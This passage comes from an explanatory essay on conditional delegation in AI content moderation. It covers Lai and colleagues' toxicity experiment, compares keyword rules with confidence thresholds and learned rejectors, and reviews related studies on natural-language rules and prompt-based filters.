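A very common word also does little to pick out a region where the model can be trusted. If the list includes "you", "I" and "my", the model may act on most of the comments on the site, which is nearly the same as using the model alone. The bonus encouraged such words on Wikipedia, where 89% of the model's reports were correct. A rule only had to be right more than half the time, so almost any common word would have raised a participant's pay. Participants chose mostly swear words, which was more cautious than the bonus justified.

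The researchers also used the correct labels to find the words for which the model's flags were most often right, among words that appeared in at least 100 comments. On Wikipedia, the top ten included "college", "July", "quality" and "username". Hardly anyone would think of searching for these, and some probably reached the top by luck. Suppose the model flags eight comments that contain "July", and the word has no bearing on its accuracy. With its usual 0.89 probability of being right about each, the model still has a 39% chance of being right about all eight. A moderation team that searches automatically for such words should therefore test them on fresh comments before relying on them.

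The experiment had no such second test and scored each participant's rules on the same comments the participant had searched. Participants never saw the correct labels, so they couldn't simply pick the words with the best scores. But the results don't show how the rules would perform on future comments.

### Explanations made people faster but not better

| | Manual rules | Predicted labels | Local explanations | Global explanations |
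|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 9.7 | 12.7 | 11.1 | 9.6 |
| Rules per minute | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Overlap with the model's 15 main words | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

With only the predicted labels, participants spent longer on the task and wrote fewer rules per minute. With the global list, they were as fast as people writing manual rules. The only statistically significant pairwise difference in speed was between predicted labels and global explanations. The higher overlap suggests that people took words from the list instead of thinking of their own, which may explain this difference.

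Neither kind of explanation significantly improved the rules on either site. On Reddit, the global list made them worse, with a statistically significant drop in union precision from 0.68 with predicted labels alone to 0.59 with the list. The list showed the words the model used most often, which is a poor guide to where its predictions are correct. Only six of the 15 words on the Reddit list gave better precision than the model alone, while most of those on the Wikipedia list did.

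Lai and colleagues suggest that the list led people to choose common but unreliable words, such as one swear word that usually signals an attack on Wikipedia. Reddit users often swear without attacking anyone. But this word doesn't explain the gap, because on Reddit 58.6% of participants chose it whether they had the list or saw only predicted labels. Other unreliable words on the list probably contributed more to it.

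A list could be more useful if it ranked words by the model's estimated precision. The researchers suggest using the model's confidence for this, or reminding people to look for wrong predictions before adding a word. Using confidence would bring back the problem that the model can be confident where it is wrong. Reminders would slow people down, but people are involved because the model's predictions need checking.

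Participants also had trouble telling how good the model was overall. Among those who saw only predicted labels, average trust in the model on a scale of 1 to 5 was 3.6 on Wikipedia, where it was correct on about 89% of the comments it flagged, and 3.8 on Reddit, where it was correct on about 54%. Their confidence in their own rules was also slightly higher on Reddit. Neither difference was statistically significant, but participants who could recognise an unreliable model should have trusted it much less on Reddit. They could still recognise good words for their rules, as the gains in precision show. They may also have judged the Reddit comments by a broader definition of toxicity than the one behind the labels, which would have made the model seem more accurate to them than its score.

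### What experienced moderators and newer models might change

Moderators know their community's slang and running jokes, and usually have records of past decisions they could test rules on. Lai and colleagues expect them to do better than crowdworkers. That is plausible, but the same knowledge would also improve manual rules, so we can't tell from the experiment which design would gain more. Moderators would also have more than ten minutes and could revise their lists as people invented new insults, whereas nobody in the experiment updated a rule.

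The results depend on the model as much as on the people. BERT is an old model, and this version was trained on one site's definition of toxicity. A current language model can read a community's written policy, which might remove much of the mismatch that hurt delegation on Reddit. It would also need different delegation rules. If a model no longer confuses friendly swearing with abuse, its remaining mistakes may come from sarcasm, missing context or a vague policy, which no single keyword can identify. Rules could instead define regions by topic, language, thread type or account type, but the experiment tested only keywords.

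A community can keep the model away from comments about a group if the model tends to misjudge them. But people can also make the model's scope unfair through their own prejudices, for example by listing slang that one group uses and leaving out insults aimed at that group. Lai and colleagues raised both possibilities but did not measure errors by group.

### The untested review stage

In the general form of conditional delegation, comments outside the trustworthy regions go to a person or another model, but in the experiment they stayed up. Lai and colleagues chose this design because AutoModerator works the same way and volunteer moderators have little time, so catching every toxic comment is often a lower priority for them. The experiment therefore tested whether people can choose where a model should act, but not how well the model and reviewers would share the work.

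The Wikipedia figures give an idea of what a review stage would involve. After delegation with predicted labels, about 22,200 of the 23,100 comments had received no action, and about 1,800 of those, or 8%, were attacks. Sending all 22,200 to reviewers would save almost no labour, since people would still read 96% of the collection.

A more practical plan is to review only the comments that the model flags outside the listed words, which number about 1,190, or 5% of the collection. About 85% of them would be attacks. Reviewers who judged them all correctly would find about 1,000 more attacks and prevent about 180 wrongful removals. In the main cost example, the reviews would cost 595 and the wrongful removals 720, so reviewing these comments would be slightly cheaper than letting the model remove them all. Even a few reviewer mistakes could erase that saving, and about 790 other attacks would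 remain among the comments that the model classified as harmless.

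## What rules can do that a confidence threshold cannot

Conditional delegation made the model in the toxicity experiment more precise by letting it act on fewer comments. Raising the confidence threshold also does this, with much less effort, so rules are worth writing only if they are better at selecting which comments the model handles. A threshold selects comments by the model's score, whereas a rule selects them by features of the input, such as a word, a topic or the kind of thread.

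### Comments with the same score

Suppose a model scores 1,000 comments above 0.9. Of these, 600 are direct insults, and the model classifies 95% of them correctly. The other 400 quote someone else's abuse, often to complain about it, and the model classifies only 30% of them correctly. If the model reports all 1,000 comments, 690 of the reports are correct, for a precision of 69%.

Raising the threshold doesn't improve accuracy if direct insults and quotations score alike. Suppose the model reports 600 direct insults, of which 95% are correct reports, and 400 quotations, of which 30% are, so that 69% of all its reports are correct. If half of each kind score above 0.95, moving the threshold there leaves 300 insults and 200 quotations. Then 345 of the 500 reports are correct, which is still 69%. A rule that lets the model act only on direct insults gives 570 correct reports out of 600, or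 95%.

The rule also gives up 120 correct reports, so its value depends on what happens to the quotations. In the main cost example (missed harm 10, wrongful removal 4, review 0.5), removing all 400 costs 1,120, leaving them all up costs 1,200, and sending them to perfect reviewers costs 200. The rule is therefore much better than the threshold if people review the quotations, but slightly worse if they are all left up, despite its higher precision.

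Real models make this kind of mistake. Lai and colleagues reproduce a false alarm on a comment by a Pakistani Reddit user who had been banned from a game for typing a slur against Pakistanis. A list of slurs would not prevent that error, because the comment contains a slur. The rule needs a feature that software can detect reliably and that separates insults from quotations, such as quotation marks or the phrase "called me".

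The rule in the example makes up for poor calibration on one kind of comment. If the model scored quotations accurately, most would score well below 0.9, and an ordinary threshold would keep the model from removing them. A platform with enough labelled quotations could correct their scores separately and keep using a threshold.

### Rules and stricter models on Reddit and Wikipedia

On Reddit, a threshold of 0.93 gave Lai and colleagues' model a precision of only 58%, while participants' delegation rules averaged 59% to 68%.

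The researchers did not set the rules and the threshold to find the same number of toxic comments, so precision alone can't show which works better. But they also trained a version of the model with more weight on precision and published its recall. The recall figures below for rules are rough estimates from average precision and reward.

| | Reddit precision | Reddit recall | Wikipedia precision | Wikipedia recall |
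|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model used in the experiment | 54% | 78% | 89% | 71% |
| Stricter version | 58% | 60% | 95% | 55% |
| Delegation, predicted labels | 68% | about 54% | 94% | about 34% |
| Manual rules | 69% | about 57% | 79% | about 25% |

On Reddit, delegation was ten points more precise than the stricter model and found only slightly fewer toxic comments. A likely reason is that the two sites define toxicity differently. Raising the threshold keeps the comments that most clearly fit the model's broader definition, while a list of slurs limits reports to comments closer to the attacks that the Reddit labels cover.

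Manual rules did at least as well there without using the model. The Reddit result is therefore good evidence that people can find words that identify content the model classifies reliably, but it doesn't show that delegation rules are generally better than thresholds.

On Wikipedia, the stricter model was as precise as delegation and found far more attacks. A volunteer moderator can't retrain a model, but a higher threshold might have much the same effect on a site where the model's confidence is informative, and it would take less work than writing a list of rules.

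A platform can also combine rules with confidence thresholds. It might let the model act on comments with a listed slur at a score of 0.8, require 0.95 for other comments, and send every quotation to a person. Lai and colleagues suggest studying such combinations. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for AI agents, which it calls a delegation envelope. An agent may act alone if its action is likely enough to meet every approved condition, and the required probability can rise with the severity of the action. In moderation, suspending an account could require more certainty than hiding one comment.

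### When a rejector could find the regions itself

A rejector, the part of a learning-to-defer system that selects which items go to people, could learn to treat insults and quotations differently. To learn this, it would need the text of past comments, the model's decisions and the correct labels.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* works out when a learned rejector can improve on a threshold. It studies a first model that may pass an item to a second, more expensive one. A threshold on the first model's true chance of being right is as good as any other rule if it ranks items in the same order as the difference between the two models' chances. The paper identifies three situations in which a threshold can fail:

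- the second model is a specialist, good at only some items;
- some labels are close to random, so the second model does no better than the first;
- the data have changed since training.

In image tests of all three, small networks trained to predict when deferral would help did better than the confidence threshold. The networks used only the first model's outputs, but these included a probability for every image category. Those probabilities indicated roughly what the image showed, so they contained much more information than a single toxicity score does.

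Learned rejectors can also find regions that exist only in their training data. In one test, the second model was supposed to specialise in dogs but had also trained on 8% of the other pictures, which made its advantage harder to predict. One of the rejectors, though a very small network, fitted its training images well but did much worse on new ones.

Mozannar and Sontag's method needs samples of a reviewer's decisions, as well as correct labels, to learn when the reviewer will do better than the model. A forum that has just installed a ready-made model may have neither. But a moderator who reads 20 of the flagged quotations will find about 14 mistakes, which is enough to justify a rule. Smaller differences are harder to see. A precision of 69% measured on 80 comments has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a moderator could easily mistake an average region for a good one.

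*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (2026) describes a compromise in which software learns the rules from data but people can read them. A defer tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an item and ends in a decision or a deferral. Deferred items go to another tree, and whatever the last tree defers goes to a fallback model. The paper proves that the whole system can be written as a list with one rule for each end point that gives a decision. For example, three trees with four, three and two such end points produce a list of nine rules.

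In that design, the readable rules decide the easy cases and an opaque model handles the rest. A moderation team could instead use trees of the same form to choose which comments its model may decide, and send the rest to a reviewer. The team would still need labelled data, but moderators could check the rules before using them.

### The benefits and costs of written rules

Rules let a community limit the model before it makes any mistakes. Moderators don't need to collect examples of wrongful removals before keeping it out of a support thread for abuse survivors, where people often repeat what someone said to them. Even if the model is usually accurate there, they can keep it out because a mistake would be unusually harmful.

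People can also inspect written rules. If a user appeals, a moderator can see which rule let the model decide on the comment, and narrow or delete that rule. The rule shows only why the model was allowed to decide, not why it labeled the comment toxic.

Rules need regular maintenance. Lai and colleagues cite earlier research showing that moderators already update their AutoModerator lists often. Delegation rules also depend on the model, so moderators should recheck them whenever the model changes. A new version might classify quotations more accurately but misclassify a joke that the old one got right.

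Rules also give people a way to evade moderation. If the model may act only on comments that contain "idiot", a user can write "1diot" and escape even if the model would have recognised the insult. Moderators could instead list the places where the model may *not* act and trust it everywhere else. The model could then act on new spellings, but abusers could put their insults in quotation marks if quotations were on the list, and the model would keep making mistakes in any unreliable region nobody had noticed.

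*CHAIRO* (2026) points out that simple keyword rules can't capture harassment expressed through metaphor or euphemism, and that people can't list every form of it by hand. The paper proposes a way to generate moderation rules with language models.

### Finding regions automatically and describing them in words

Software can search for reliable regions and describe them in plain language. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, present their method as a way to learn conditional delegation rules automatically. They apply it to a different arrangement, in which a person makes every decision and can choose to use the AI's answer. The method has four steps:

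1. Collect people's decisions with and without the AI, along with the correct answers.
2. Convert each item into a list of numbers, so that similar items are close together, and search for regions where people rely on the AI too much or too little.
3. Ask a language model to describe each region, then show it similar items from outside and unusual ones from inside so that it can improve the description.
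4. Teach people the resulting rules with examples and feedback.

In one example, the language model first described a region as highways at night. After a counterexample with many cars, it added to the description that the roads were clear of traffic.

In the main test, people judged whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light. The AI alone was right 79.0% of the time and people alone 78.5%. People who had the AI but no lessons scored 77.2%, and those who took the lessons scored 82.6%, a statistically significant gain. People given a simpler tutorial, with regions from another method and no descriptions, scored 80.4%. The difference between the two tutorials could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show how much the descriptions contributed.

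The lessons had no effect in a second test, where people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. They scored 75.0% without the lessons and 74.4% with them.

The method was also poor at recovering regions that the researchers had planted in simulated data. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, it scored between 0.02 and 0.17 on three datasets. This is a serious weakness for moderation because a team would approve the description, but the software would apply the mathematical region behind it, and the two might cover different comments.

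Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had failed with a language model. They first checked whether the models had consistent weaknesses to teach. In a set of school mathematics problems covering 49 skills, GPT-3.5 was wrong at least a third of the time on five skills, which accounted for 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one such skill, which accounted for 11% of its errors. A short list of weak spots may therefore cover a smaller share of a better model's mistakes, at least when people group problems by skill.

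Next they tested whether software could find these known weaknesses. The descriptions from Mozannar and colleagues' method never averaged above 3.25 on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Simply giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often did better, with scores of up to about 4.5.

In a final test, 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, took the same lessons and tried to predict when the model would fail. Eighteen improved, but the effect varied greatly by subject. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts. It fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied lessons to questions the lessons didn't fit. Plain-language delegation rules would have the same problem. A rule such as "Let the model decide direct insults" is easy to understand, but a person or a system still has to recognise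 which items are direct insults.

### Rules, labelled examples and prompts

Language models make it possible to describe unwanted content without listing words. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, compared three ways for people to build a personal filter. They recruited 37 people with no programming experience, mostly university students, and asked them to imagine that they ran a YouTube channel with a flood of comments on gun control. Each person first marked 100 test comments to keep or remove, then spent 15 minutes on each method:

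- labelling examples to train a small model;
- writing keyword rules, with suggestions for similar words and spellings;
- writing prompts for GPT-4.

Rules and prompts had similar precision, but prompts caught 23 percentage points more of the comments that people wanted to remove. Participants wanted to remove about 35 of the 100 comments on average, so prompts caught about eight more than rules did. Accuracy was almost the same for all three methods, so prompts must also have removed about eight more comments that people wanted to keep. Whether prompts are better therefore depends on how much a person minds each kind of error.

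Prompts were also quicker to develop, reaching 95% of their best combined score for precision and recall within five minutes on average. After that, people struggled to improve them. One participant couldn't get GPT-4 to distinguish threats from harmless uses of "shoot" and "kill". Another found that GPT-4 had removed the comment "Jessica is the best", and a third found that it had left up a comment pasted into the prompt as an example of what to remove.

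People understood the mistakes their keyword rules made better, though they couldn't always fix them. No method was a clear favourite. People found rules easiest for avoiding a specific subject, such as news of a particular bombing, and prompts easiest for broad categories they could already define. Labelling suited those who could recognise unwanted comments but couldn't explain what made them unwanted.

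The keyword rules in this study removed every match, so they were manual rules. But some participants came close to conditional delegation by writing prompts that listed particular insults, hoping GPT-4 would catch misspellings without removing anything else. These prompts relied on GPT-4 itself to stay within the list, whereas in conditional delegation separate software checks whether a comment falls within the model's scope, so the model can't act outside it by misinterpreting an instruction.

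### Conditional delegation with language models

No published experiment appears to have tested conditional delegation with a modern language model as the moderator. The nearest evidence suggests that delegating by community rule may be more useful than delegating by the words an item contains. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), a study of moderation criteria on Reddit, found that language models were only moderately accurate and had trouble with community-specific rules that went beyond the common ones against incivility and hate speech. Moderators could, for example, let a model enforce the rule against insults and enforce the rule against off-topic jokes themselves.

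*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues against relying on written policies and prompts, because moderation also requires deliberation, appeals and interpretation of a community's values, and because AI can only draw on the past. Delegation rules have a similar limitation, since moderators base them on how the model handled past comments. They can keep a model away from known disputes, but they can't cover a new one until someone notices it.

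A fair test would compare a threshold, a set of written rules, a learned rejector, and a combination of rules and thresholds, using the same model and having each method act on the same number of comments. It would score them on new comments and count wrongful removals and missed harm separately for each group of users. It would also record the hours moderators spent writing and updating rules, since they could have spent that time reviewing comments. Reddit's Rules Hub, where moderators choose which rules a language model enforces, would be a good place to run the test.
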